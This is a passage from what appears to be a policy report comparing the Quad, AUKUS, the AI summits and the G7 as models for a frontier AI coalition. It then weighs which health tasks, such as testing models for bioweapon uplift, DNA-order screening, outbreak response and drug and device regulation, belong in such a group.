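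The same statement gives an early count of deliveries. Later ones come from the leaders' statement of May 2022, in the Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents (2022), and from Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Health Security*:

| Doses delivered | Worldwide | Indo-Pacific |
|---|---|---|
| By September 2021 | Not given | Nearly 79 million |
| By May 2022 | Over 670 million | At least 265 million |
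| Latest official total | Almost 800 million | Over 400 million |

By the official count, the four countries delivered about two-thirds of the donations they had pledged. RAND's figure implies about a quarter. The counts differ in which doses they credit to the Quad. Think Global Health attributes the 290 million to India alone, because the other three countries gave their doses through bilateral agreements rather than in the Quad's name. Many of those doses would probably have gone out without the Quad, so the official total overstates what the group achieved, although its members did give more than 290 million.

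The production pledge failed even though the manufacturing capacity existed. The US lent Biological E $50 million, and by the end of 2021 the company could make 75 million doses a month of Corbevax, its own vaccine. In 2022 it added capacity for 50 million doses a month of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. At the combined rate of 125 million a month, it could have made a billion doses in eight months.

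The vaccine capacity came too late. India suspended vaccine exports two weeks after the March summit because infections were rising at home, and announced only in September that exports would restart (The Wire, 2021). By the time the factory was ready, the pandemic was receding and reports of strokes had made people wary of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. Biological E sold its remaining stock to Johnson & Johnson.

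The plan relied on factories in one country, and that country needed the vaccines first. A group that shares frontier AI models faces much the same problem when nearly all the models come from the US.

RAND also compares the Quad unfavourably with COVAX, which delivered nearly 2 billion doses. But by May 2022 the Quad countries had pledged about $5.2 billion to COVAX's fund for poorer countries, roughly 40% of what governments had contributed. They may well have done more for vaccination through COVAX, which was designed to buy and ship vaccines, than through the Quad. In 2023 they broadened the vaccine partnership into one on health security, with money for disease surveillance and laboratories.

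### Did the civilian work keep India involved?

India shares a disputed land border with China and has long avoided alliances. The Diplomat's *How India Influences the Quad* (2022) argues that health, infrastructure and climate projects suited India because they kept the Quad from looking like a military pact, and that working together on them would make defence cooperation easier later. RAND agrees that the revived Quad played down security largely to reassure India.

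The group's handling of Ukraine offers some support. Three members condemned Russia's invasion in 2022, but India refused to. The leaders met anyway and agreed on a statement that described a humanitarian crisis without naming Russia. If they had met only to discuss military threats, that disagreement would have been much harder to set aside.

The less favourable view is that the civilian projects let the members avoid deciding what the Quad was for. In December 2024 the United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, brought together more than 40 officials and experts from the four countries. They supported work on disasters and other non-military threats but disagreed about open defence cooperation, which some thought would damage the group's reputation as a provider of public goods. At a second meeting in February 2026, participants still considered maritime security the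 most controversial and difficult area, according to the centre's *Meeting the moment* (2026).

The projects also failed to reassure some governments outside the group. RAND reports that work on maritime surveillance stalled because Southeast Asian governments suspected that its real purpose was to watch China. Small budgets made this worse, because a group that spends little on its civilian promises gives people reason to doubt that those promises are its main concern.

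Both views could be right. The civilian agenda may have kept India involved by postponing an argument about security. The best evidence is what India did when the civilian agenda shrank.

### The return to four priorities

In July 2025 the Quad's foreign ministers chose four priorities, according to the Thai newspaper The Nation. The Australian Foreign Minister's *Factsheet* (2026) lists them as maritime and transnational security, economic prosperity and security, critical and emerging technology, and humanitarian assistance and emergency response. Vaccines and climate change were no longer separate priorities.

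The change had at least two causes. Experts had complained for some time that the agenda covered too many subjects. The new Trump administration also had little interest in climate work and wanted the group to deal more openly with security.

India stayed in the Quad. It hosted the foreign ministers in May 2026, and in November it agreed to a joint exercise for the four countries' maritime patrol aircraft, planned for Guam in March 2027. Hindustan Times' *Quad leaders unveil initiatives to boost Indo-Pacific trade, connectivity; oppose coercion* describes it as the first such exercise in a Quad context. That suggests India needed the civilian agenda less than it had in 2021, perhaps because of its border clashes with China. But its foreign secretary presented the exercise as a way to deal with illegal fishing and trafficking, so India still cared how the group looked.

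The smaller agenda didn't protect the Quad from disputes over other issues, such as trade with the US. The group's July 2025 statement promised a leaders' summit in India later that year, according to The Wire. The Star's *Quad foreign ministers fight for relevance in New Delhi* (2026) reports that the summit didn't take place because Trump declined to travel without a trade deal between the US and India. The leaders went almost 26 months without meeting.

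Officials kept working in the meantime. During 2025 the four countries' coastguards carried out their first joint mission, the ministers launched an initiative on critical minerals, and officials held a conference on ports and a field exercise on moving relief supplies. An AI safety group should probably give its routine work to officials who meet even when their leaders are not talking to each other.

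Some Quad projects survived much better than others. Islands Business' *The Quad’s accountability gap* notes that the May 2026 statement omitted the cancer programme announced in 2024 and only briefly mentioned space cooperation, a major theme in 2021. Maritime projects kept building on one another. The article attributes the uneven results to the lack of a secretariat or any standing body to carry out decisions, and The Strategist's *India in the Quad* makes a similar criticism of small voluntary groups in general.

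But the maritime projects had no secretariat either. They did have navies and coastguards, which already have staff and budgets and patrol the same seas every day. The Quad had no comparable agency for cervical cancer. How well a new issue fits the work members' agencies already do may matter more than the number of issues.

### The Quad at the end of 2026

The leaders finally met in Manila on 17 November 2026. The *Quad Leaders' Summit Joint Press Release* (Prime Minister of Australia, 2026) announces work on maritime surveillance, undersea cables, cyber security and business ties, but has no item on health or climate. It also endorses a "Super Intelligence Accelerator" to fund access to AI and help countries in the region use it. The name uses Trump's preferred term for AI.

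Trump put the accelerator's budget at more than $85 million, according to NDTV's *In Manila, PM Modi And Trump Give Quad New Strategic Direction*. That exceeds RAND's estimate of the total for all the Quad's earlier projects, excluding vaccines. The press release promises "trusted" AI but doesn't mention testing models or reporting incidents. The Quad has therefore added AI to its agenda as a matter of economic competition and technology security, leaving protection from AI's risks to others.

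Dasgupta (2026), in *‘The Quad isn’t out of the woods’*, thought the Manila meeting had only somewhat eased concerns about the Quad's fading momentum. Lisa Curtis was more positive in June, arguing in *Does the Quad Still Matter?* (Curtis, Lalwani and colleagues, 2026) that the foreign ministers had reinvigorated the group. She took China's objection to the meeting as perhaps the clearest sign of its success. That is weak evidence, since China also objected in 2007, shortly before the group collapsed.

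The Quad still has the same four members. Widening the agenda brought in guests for the talks on Covid-19 but no new members.

### AUKUS and its second track

Australia, the UK and the US announced AUKUS on 15 September 2021, nine days before the Quad's leaders first met in person. They mainly plan to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. Their 2023 schedule has the US selling Australia at least three submarines from the early 2030s, after which Britain and Australia would build a new type. Australia expects to spend between A$268 billion and A$368 billion on the programme by the mid-2050s.

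The founders also included a second track, usually called Pillar Two, for advanced military technology. It began with four subjects: AI, cyber, quantum technology and undersea capabilities. In April 2022 the members added hypersonic weapons, electronic warfare, innovation and information sharing. The list doubled in seven months, but every item, like the submarines, was meant to give the three militaries an advantage over China's.

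AUKUS also took some pressure off the Quad. The Atlantic Council expected the two groups to complement each other, with AUKUS working on defence and the Quad on non-military issues. A more critical 2022 article from ICAS, a research institute on US–China relations, argued that AUKUS had taken over the Quad's job of deterring China at sea. The division suited India, since three close allies could work on submarines without asking it to join a military pact. Business Standard reports that India's foreign secretary called AUKUS a "security alliance" in September 2021 and described the Quad as a different kind of group.

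Pillar Two has produced trials, agreements and some changes to the law:

- **AI trials.** In April 2023 the three countries tested AI-equipped drones and ground vehicles together at Upavon in southern England. The systems found and tracked military targets, and the teams exchanged AI models and retrained them while the drones were in the air.
- **Submarine detection.** In December 2023 defence ministers announced shared algorithms to help patrol aircraft process sonar data.
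- **Radar.** The three are building a network of radars, with one site in each country, to track objects in deep space.
- **Hypersonics.** An agreement of November 2024 provides for up to six joint test campaigns by 2028, with a budget of $252 million.
- **Export rules.** From September 2024 the US let much of its defence trade with Australia and Britain go ahead without individual licences, though it kept a list of excluded technologies.

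The last item took nearly three years to arrive, but it may prove the most useful, because companies in the three countries had needed permission for even routine exchanges. The trials show that the members can make their systems work together, but a trial is still a long way from equipment that troops use every day.

The submarine plan has run into serious trouble, though Pillar Two doesn't seem to be the cause. American shipyards have been finishing about 1.2 attack submarines a year. They would need to build two a year for the US Navy alone, and about 2.33 to also replace those sold to Australia. The Pentagon began reviewing the whole arrangement in June 2025, and Trump publicly backed the submarine sale that October. An AI trial uses none of the welders or dry docks that the submarines need. It may compete for ministers' attention, but that matters much less than the shortage of shipyard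 capacity.

The second track also changed who could take part. In April 2024 the three defence ministers announced that they were considering working with Japan on Pillar Two projects, and in September the three countries' leaders added Canada, New Zealand and South Korea to the talks. New Zealand has barred nuclear-powered ships from its waters since the 1980s, so it could not have joined the submarine track. The talks covered participation in particular projects, not full membership. The ministers would judge candidates partly on their technology, finances and ability to protect sensitive information.

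That last condition is likely to slow expansion, as it would for any group that shares unreleased AI models. The original three members had already worked together. *The Quad, AUKUS, and I2U2 Formats* describes AUKUS as a link between two existing American alliances, and the US had shared submarine reactor technology with Britain since 1958. The three are probably willing to share secrets more because of those decades of practice than because they chose their agenda well.

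### How AI safety lost its place at the summits

Unlike the Quad, the AI summits had a clear first subject. The UK called the November 2023 meeting at Bletchley Park to discuss the risks of frontier AI, and each later host chose a broader agenda.

| Summit | Themes | Place of safety |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Risks of frontier AI | Main subject; 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU signed a declaration |
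| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | One of three themes; 16 companies made safety commitments |
| Paris, February 2025 | Public-interest AI, work, innovation and culture, trust, governance | Part of the theme of trust; the final statement took note of earlier commitments |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Seven working groups, from skills to science | One working group, on safe and trusted AI |

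The Seoul summit is evidence that a wider agenda does not always weaken safety work. It added two themes, yet it produced the most specific promise of the series. The 16 companies agreed to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risk below that level.

The Paris summit attracted investment pledges worth hundreds of billions of euros but added no comparable commitment on frontier models. Its broad final statement satisfied neither the US, which wanted less attention to risk, nor the UK, which wanted more, and neither country signed it. The US vice president, JD Vance, criticised "hand-wringing about safety" at the summit, while the British government complained that the text did too little on national security.

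The G7 followed a different path. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, found that the French president, François Mitterrand, mentioned AI in a 1982 address, but that the subject then all but vanished from the group's documents until 2016, when a joint declaration endorsed research into AI and robotics. For several years the group wrote mostly about AI's benefits, though it mentioned bias and misuse. After the release of ChatGPT, Japan used its 2023 presidency to start the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct that asked developers to test for biological threats and for models that could copy themselves.

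In 2024, G7 documents discussed the benefits and risks of AI together. In June 2025, the G7 leaders issued a statement in Alberta on AI for prosperity that does not contain the word "safety". The main concerns it raised were the strain on power grids and the danger of countries or people missing out on the technology. Kraus found no mention in it of AI-enabled biological weapons or fraud with deepfakes (realistic fake video or audio).

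The G7, an economic club, added AI safety to its agenda and dropped it when members returned to economics. The Quad did the same with cancer and vaccines. Members of a broad economic coalition may likewise treat frontier safety as an extra. At the AI summits, however, safety lost ground even though it was the founding issue.

### Did the agenda change first, or the governments?

The French case suggests that wider agendas didn't push safety aside, because governments' concern about risk had weakened before the summits' agendas grew. In 2022 France proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models, but by late 2023 it had joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for them. That was more than a year before France hosted the Paris summit, and before any AI summit had widened its agenda.

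Kraus connects the change to Mistral, a French developer that raised €105 million in June 2023. Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder and former digital minister in Emmanuel Macron's government, warned that the costs of complying with the Act could kill the company. France now had an AI industry to protect. Donald Trump's election in November 2024 reinforced the trend but can't explain a change that began a year earlier.

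Governments also gave safety less priority outside the summits, where a crowded agenda can't explain the change. In the first half of 2025, the European Commission withdrew a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI, and the US Congress considered blocking most state AI laws. Britain kept delaying its own AI bill. NATO published a plan to adopt new technology faster and accept more risk when buying it. The simplest explanation is that governments had come to care more about growth and competition, and then set the summit and G7 agendas to match.

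In 2026, the priorities of some G7 governments changed again, and the texts they agreed to changed with them. After a summer of serious incidents, France, Japan, Canada and the UK signed the Paris Declaration, which includes promises on evaluation and loss of control. All four belong to the G7, whose leaders had left the word "safety" out of their statement 17 months earlier.

The wide agenda may still have done some harm of its own. It let a host run a successful summit without making progress on safety, because the host could announce investments and new initiatives instead. If the series had covered only safety, France would have had to work on safety or admit that it was dropping the subject. It might also have declined to host, and the series might have ended after Seoul. Nobody can know which would have happened, but it is telling that governments put their new 2026 commitments into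 a separate text rather than wait for the next summit.

Some safety work continued through the lean period. Kraus mentions the safety institutes' joint tests and the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned at Bletchley. Both had specialist staff and a task that didn't depend on what leaders chose to discuss that year. The Quad's officials kept working through their leaders' long absence for much the same reason.

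### Why three cases are less than three tests

The biggest changes in all three cases came at almost the same time. News of the Pentagon's AUKUS review broke on 11 June 2025, the G7 leaders issued their prosperity statement on 17 June, and the Quad's foreign ministers chose their four priorities on 1 July. All three followed the change of government in Washington that January. The US is the most powerful member of each group, so its politics may explain much of what looks like a pattern in how small groups behave.

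Groups may also widen their agendas because they are already in difficulty. According to The Diplomat, the revived Quad struggled from 2017 to find a shared basis for its work. If its members turned to vaccines and climate change because they couldn't agree on security, that disagreement could explain both the long agenda and the poor delivery. In that case, shortening the agenda would not resolve the disagreement.

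A fair test would compare groups that had similar disagreements but differed in whether they widened their agendas. It would have to include groups that stayed narrow and stopped meeting, which studies like this tend to leave out because nobody writes about them any more. The closest available case is the first Quad, which had the same four members as the later one and collapsed before it had any civilian projects to offer. The comparison is poor, because Australia and India had much less reason to fear China in 2008 than in 2017.

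The cases do provide evidence against some of the stronger claims about scope. AUKUS took on eight areas of technology without visibly harming its submarine work, so adding issues does not always damage a group's original work. The Quad cut its agenda, but a trade dispute still kept it from holding a summit for another 16 months, so a narrow agenda does not prevent other disputes from disrupting a group. The Quad's vaccine programme delivered least on tasks for which the Quad had no staff, factories or buyers of its own.

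## Which health questions belong in a frontier AI group

Supporters of a wider agenda often suggest that AI groups take up health, and the Quad's vaccine partnership shows how easily a security group can do so. But "health" covers at least five separate tasks: testing whether models help people make biological weapons, screening orders for synthetic DNA, responding to outbreaks, approving drugs developed with AI, and regulating the AI used in clinics. A group could take on one of these without the others.

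Three tests help decide which health questions belong in a frontier AI group. Does the work need access to frontier models, or to findings too dangerous to publish? Do the same states matter for this work as for frontier AI? Does another body already do the work?

| Job | Frontier models or secret findings? | Same states? | Who does it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons testing | Both | Mostly | Developers and a few national institutes |
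| DNA screening | Some secret findings | Partly | Suppliers, under national rules and voluntary standards |
| Outbreaks | Rarely | No, every state matters | World Health Organization (WHO) |
| Drug approval | No | Partly | National regulators, through a council that sets common requirements |
| AI in clinics | Sometimes | Partly | National regulators, through a forum on medical devices |

Only weapons testing clearly belongs in a frontier AI group.

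### Testing for help with biological weapons

Models do very well on written tests of biology. The Virology Capabilities Test, designed by the non-profit SecureBio, has 322 questions about what to do when an experiment goes wrong. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that about three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on the parts they took, while the latest models scored 55% to 61%. Novices using models scored 28%, far below what the models scored alone.

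Novices still do far better on biology tasks with an AI model than without one, at least when the tasks are done on a computer. In a study published in February 2026, novices worked on eight sets of these tasks for up to 13 hours. Those with models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence.

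Laboratory results are much weaker. In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran an eight-week randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. The tasks together modelled the work of making a virus. Half the participants could use only the internet, while the others could also use leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%).

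So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, reports that the AI group did better on most individual steps. The researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have been anything from a hindrance to a large help.

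SecureBio and RAND studied the novices' conversations with the models and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Developers can fix bad advice, and the models in the trial are now well over a year old, so newer models might help novices more. Better models might not have changed much if the novices had failed only because they lacked hands-on skill.

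Other trials leave large gaps. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot in which only ten staff at Los Alamos, a US government laboratory, tried a routine task with bacteria. None had laboratory experience. People with some training may gain more than novices, because they ask better questions and notice wrong answers. In a 2026 trial by Anthropic, PhD-level biologists planned a response to a hypothetical weapons task. They scored 0.64 out of 1 with a model and 0.37 without one, but even the best plans were not fully workable. Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial with experts.

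None of these trials can measure how many people would attempt an attack. David Manheim, a risk researcher quoted in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, thinks the first question to ask about terrorism is why there is so little of it. People who want to kill on a large scale rarely have the skills to do so. But some of the suspicious requests that Anthropic has blocked seem to have come from state laboratories, according to Enikos's Greek account of *New York Times* reporting. Staff at such laboratories would already have those skills.

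The British and American governments run the best-known official tests of frontier AI models. In December 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that major models could reliably write protocols for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments. In the US, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST, does the testing. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), Steph Guerra describes her work there building up the government's capacity to test models for national security risks. *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Bad Actors Create Bioweapons* (Jackson, 2025) reports that OpenAI consults both bodies on its biology tests and safeguards.

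The two governments agreed in April 2024 to share information about models' capabilities and risks. The public sees general findings but not the details of the dangerous tasks, so outsiders can't tell how much the institutes share with each other. In May 2024, 26 nations agreed to work together on thresholds for AI that could help create biological weapons, but the Network's published joint exercises have not tested for that danger.

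Testing AI models for biological weapons risks belongs in a frontier AI group for three reasons. First, testers need unreleased models, sometimes with the safeguards switched off, and the detailed results could help an attacker. Second, the states with frontier developers matter most. Third, no international body does this work, since the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors.

One difficulty is that the relevant states include China. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a pre-release test in which the developer, Reflection, compared how much Beam and Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, helped novices plan a hypothetical weapon. The test was small and involved no laboratory work. The comparison makes sense as a way to measure how much danger a new model adds to what people can already download. But it also means that the most capable Chinese open model partly determines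 what an American company considers acceptable. A group without China could test Kimi, but it couldn't ask for changes before release.

Some of the most worrying tools are also not frontier models in the usual sense. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI trained on genomes to design 16 working viruses that infect bacteria, not people. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* notes that fairly small models can do this if trained on the right data. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations would miss them, so a group that tests for biological danger needs to choose some models by what they can do, whatever their size.

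### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Someone who designs a pathogen on a computer still has to make it, and many laboratories order their DNA from specialised companies. A careful supplier compares each order with a database of dangerous sequences and checks who the customer is. Staff then examine any match and can refuse the order.

Screening synthetic DNA orders protects people whichever AI model the customer used, and even if they used none. But a customer refused by one supplier can try another with laxer checks. In June 2026 scientists and AI executives signed an open letter asking for stricter controls. The US has since imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, and Homeland Security Newswire reports that biosecurity experts gave them tempered praise. The European Commission had already proposed binding rules in December 2025.

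Frontier AI matters to screening mainly because it could help people evade the checks. In 2025, researchers led by Microsoft reported that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that screening software missed many of them. They worked with suppliers on a software fix before publishing, and a Geneva-based non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), controls access to the most sensitive data. They did this without an intergovernmental AI group.

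The relevant states are those with DNA suppliers, including some with no frontier AI developer. Suppliers have had their own screening consortium since 2009, and IBBIS works on common tools and standards. An AI group could help by passing on what it learns. If its testers found that a new model could disguise a dangerous sequence, they should warn the people who maintain the screening software that same week. But governments and bodies that already deal with suppliers should decide which orders a company must refuse.

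RAND's researchers make a similar division when they recommend several layers of protection, since no single safeguard will stop every attacker. The layers are restricting access to dangerous capabilities, screening for the materials, detecting misuse, and deterring and responding to attacks. An AI group could do much to restrict access and detect misuse, but it would mostly provide information for screening, deterrence and response.

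### Outbreaks and the World Health Organization

Detecting and reporting outbreaks depends on nurses who notice unusual cases, laboratories that identify the cause and governments that admit there is a problem. AI can help people search news and medical reports for early signs, but this doesn't usually require an unreleased model. Outbreaks can also begin anywhere, so a group of ten or twenty technologically advanced states would leave out most of the places where the first warning might come from.

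WHO already connects those places. Under the International Health Regulations, a government must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event as a possible international emergency. WHO checks reports, alerts other countries and can declare an emergency. It also sends experts, but it cannot force a country to admit them. It coordinates the laboratories whose samples determine which strains go into each year's flu vaccines.

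The US left WHO on 22 January 2026, a year after Donald Trump gave notice. The US had been WHO's largest funder, and WHO cut its planned budget for 2026–27 by about a fifth, to $4.2 billion. American health officials also no longer take part regularly in WHO's work. The US has instead made health agreements with individual countries, beginning with Kenya in December 2025.

America's departure from the existing body weakens the answer to the third test, because that body no longer includes the country with most of the leading AI developers. An AI group that included the US would still be a poor substitute for it, though America's partners might be tempted to use one to draw the US back into outbreak work. The group would lack most of the countries that need to send warnings, and it would have no laboratories or medical staff.

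A frontier AI group could take on one narrow health task that no other body is well placed to do, which is planning how developers and testers would help investigate a pathogen suspected of having been made with help from AI. Developers' records might show who had asked for that help, and testers might know which models could have provided it. The group could agree in advance whom health officials should call and what developers may disclose. Because the US is outside WHO, this arrangement would need to include American officials directly.

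### Approving drugs developed with AI

Amodei proposes harmonising medical approval as one benefit of his coalition. He expects AI to produce many more drug candidates, some for currently untreatable diseases. A candidate typically spends seven to eight years in the American or European regulatory process, and he fears that a sudden increase would overwhelm regulators. He wants them to decide now what evidence they would need before letting AI replace some slow steps, such as certain animal toxicity tests. AI might also simulate comparison groups, so that trials need fewer patients.

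"Harmonising" could mean that regulators ask for the same evidence, so that a company needn't repeat studies for each market. It could also mean that they accept one another's decisions, so that one approval opens several markets. Accepting decisions would save more time but require much more trust, because one regulator's mistake could harm patients in every member country.

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) already does the first. The plan emerged at a WHO conference in Paris in 1989, and regulators and drug companies from Europe, the US and Japan started the project in Brussels in April 1990. By 2016 it had produced more than 80 guidelines on the safety, quality and effectiveness of medicines, according to *ICH Looks to Global Expansion* (Brennan, 2016). Members are expected to implement the guidelines, but each regulator still decides which drugs to approve.

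ICH began as the sort of small, like-minded group that Amodei has in mind, but in October 2015 it reorganised as a global body with an assembly of members and observers. Regulators have the final say over guidelines. China's regulator had a seat on the management committee by 2018 (Mezher, *ICH Advances Guidance, Adds New Members*, 2018). Nigeria and South Africa became members in November 2025, and by June 2026 ICH had 25 members and 43 observers (Swissmedic, *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements*, 2026).

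Before regulators can become members of the international drug standards body, they must already apply three guidelines, on how long medicines stay stable, how factories make active ingredients and how researchers run clinical trials (SBE News (2025)). This can take years. Hong Kong became a full member on 17 November 2026, three years after becoming an observer, though officials had estimated it would take eight to ten (*HK joins int'l drug standards body* (2026)).

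A coalition that excluded China would therefore be a step back for drug approval. Chinese companies develop many of the drugs that Western firms now license, so regulators have good reason to want those companies' trials to meet common standards. Regulators also don't usually need access to the model that helped design a drug, because they are judging whether the drug works and what harm it does. If a company uses AI to analyse the trial, the regulator may need to examine that system, but it can ask the company for the details.

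The best objection is that ICH may be too slow for what Amodei expects. It took 25 years to become a global body, and its guidelines often take years to write. But regulators don't have to wait for all its members. In January 2026 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) jointly issued ten principles for using AI in drug development (Al-Faruque, 2026, *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers*). The EMA has also had a confidentiality arrangement with the US since 2003, according to an EMA overview. Since 2019, the FDA has reviewed some cancer drugs at the same time as regulators in several partner countries. If governments want faster approval, they can extend arrangements like these without also negotiating over chips.

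### AI in clinics

Most medical AI that regulators have approved is quite different from the systems that worry the AI Security Institute. The FDA had authorised more than 1,500 AI-enabled devices by April 2026, and 76% were for radiology, according to BioSpace's *How AI-enabled Software as Medical Devices are Reshaping Regulatory Routes and Medicine*. A program that looks for tumours in scans can harm patients by missing one, but it can't carry out a cyberattack on a power station.

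The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) is a voluntary group that writes common guidance for medical devices. Its management committee includes regulators from the US, China, Russia, the EU, Japan and Brazil. National authorities decide whether to follow each document.

The main AI text of the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) shows how a small group's work can spread. American, British and Canadian regulators published ten principles for developing medical devices with machine learning in 2021. *IMDRF publishes AI/ML guiding principles echoing US, UK, Canadian regulators* (Al-Faruque, 2024) reports that the forum proposed an identical list in 2024. The forum adopted a final version in 2025, and by September 2026 nine members, including the US and China, had reported that they fully followed it (IMDRF, 2026). Members assess themselves, so this is weaker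 evidence than FATF's peer reviews. Still, the US and China both accepted a text that began with three Western regulators, while their governments were in a dispute over chips.

The principles are general and require little of regulators, which probably helped. The forum is now working on more detailed guidance for managing an AI device from development through everyday use. In March 2026 it agreed to release a draft for 90 days of public comment, according to IMDRF's *Outcome Statement* (2026). The American and British regulators lead the working group on this guidance, and companies take part.

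Clinical AI overlaps with frontier AI when a medical product runs on a general-purpose model. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes an FDA discussion paper on such products, whose answers can vary and whose behaviour can change when the underlying model is updated. The FDA is considering an approach similar to how hospitals assess and credential doctors. It may also accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

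A medical device regulator could use help from frontier testers. For example, if testers found that an update made a model more likely to mislead users, the regulator would want to know which medical products relied on that model. The two bodies could share the finding and a common way to report it. The AI group wouldn't need to decide whether a diagnostic chatbot was safe for patients, because that takes medical evidence and legal powers the group doesn't have.

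### Health as a reason to join

The strongest argument for giving an AI group more health work is political. Poorer states have little reason to join a narrow safety body, but better medicines and diagnostic tools would give their governments a benefit to show voters.

Health bodies can also deliver these benefits, and they are already admitting more countries. Besides the new African members of ICH, Colombia, Ghana, Indonesia and the Philippines joined the device forum as affiliates in September 2025 (MedTech Europe, *Updates from the international Medical Device Regulators forum*, 2025). A Ghanaian official who wants a say in rules for medical AI would learn more in that forum than in a group of cyber security specialists.

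This reply is right about drug rules but incomplete in two ways. ICH and the device forum write guidance but don't buy medicines or pay for computers, so a country can join both and still be unable to afford the products they help to approve. And if people can get the benefits without their government joining the AI group, those benefits give the government no reason to join.

Making health benefits exclusive would solve the second problem but do unacceptable harm. A coalition that withheld a useful drug or an outbreak warning would hurt patients to put pressure on their government. If the disease were infectious, the coalition would also endanger its own members.

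A better offer would come from the safety work itself. Members could train biologists from poorer states to test models, lend them screening software and give vetted researchers access to restricted models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already vet some users for access to advanced capabilities, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab is meant to speed up work on medicines and vaccines and to keep AI from helping anyone build a weapon. It has £100 million from the government and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. If it opened some places to scientists from countries such as Kenya, they could use the same models to study local diseases and learn to recognise dangerous requests.
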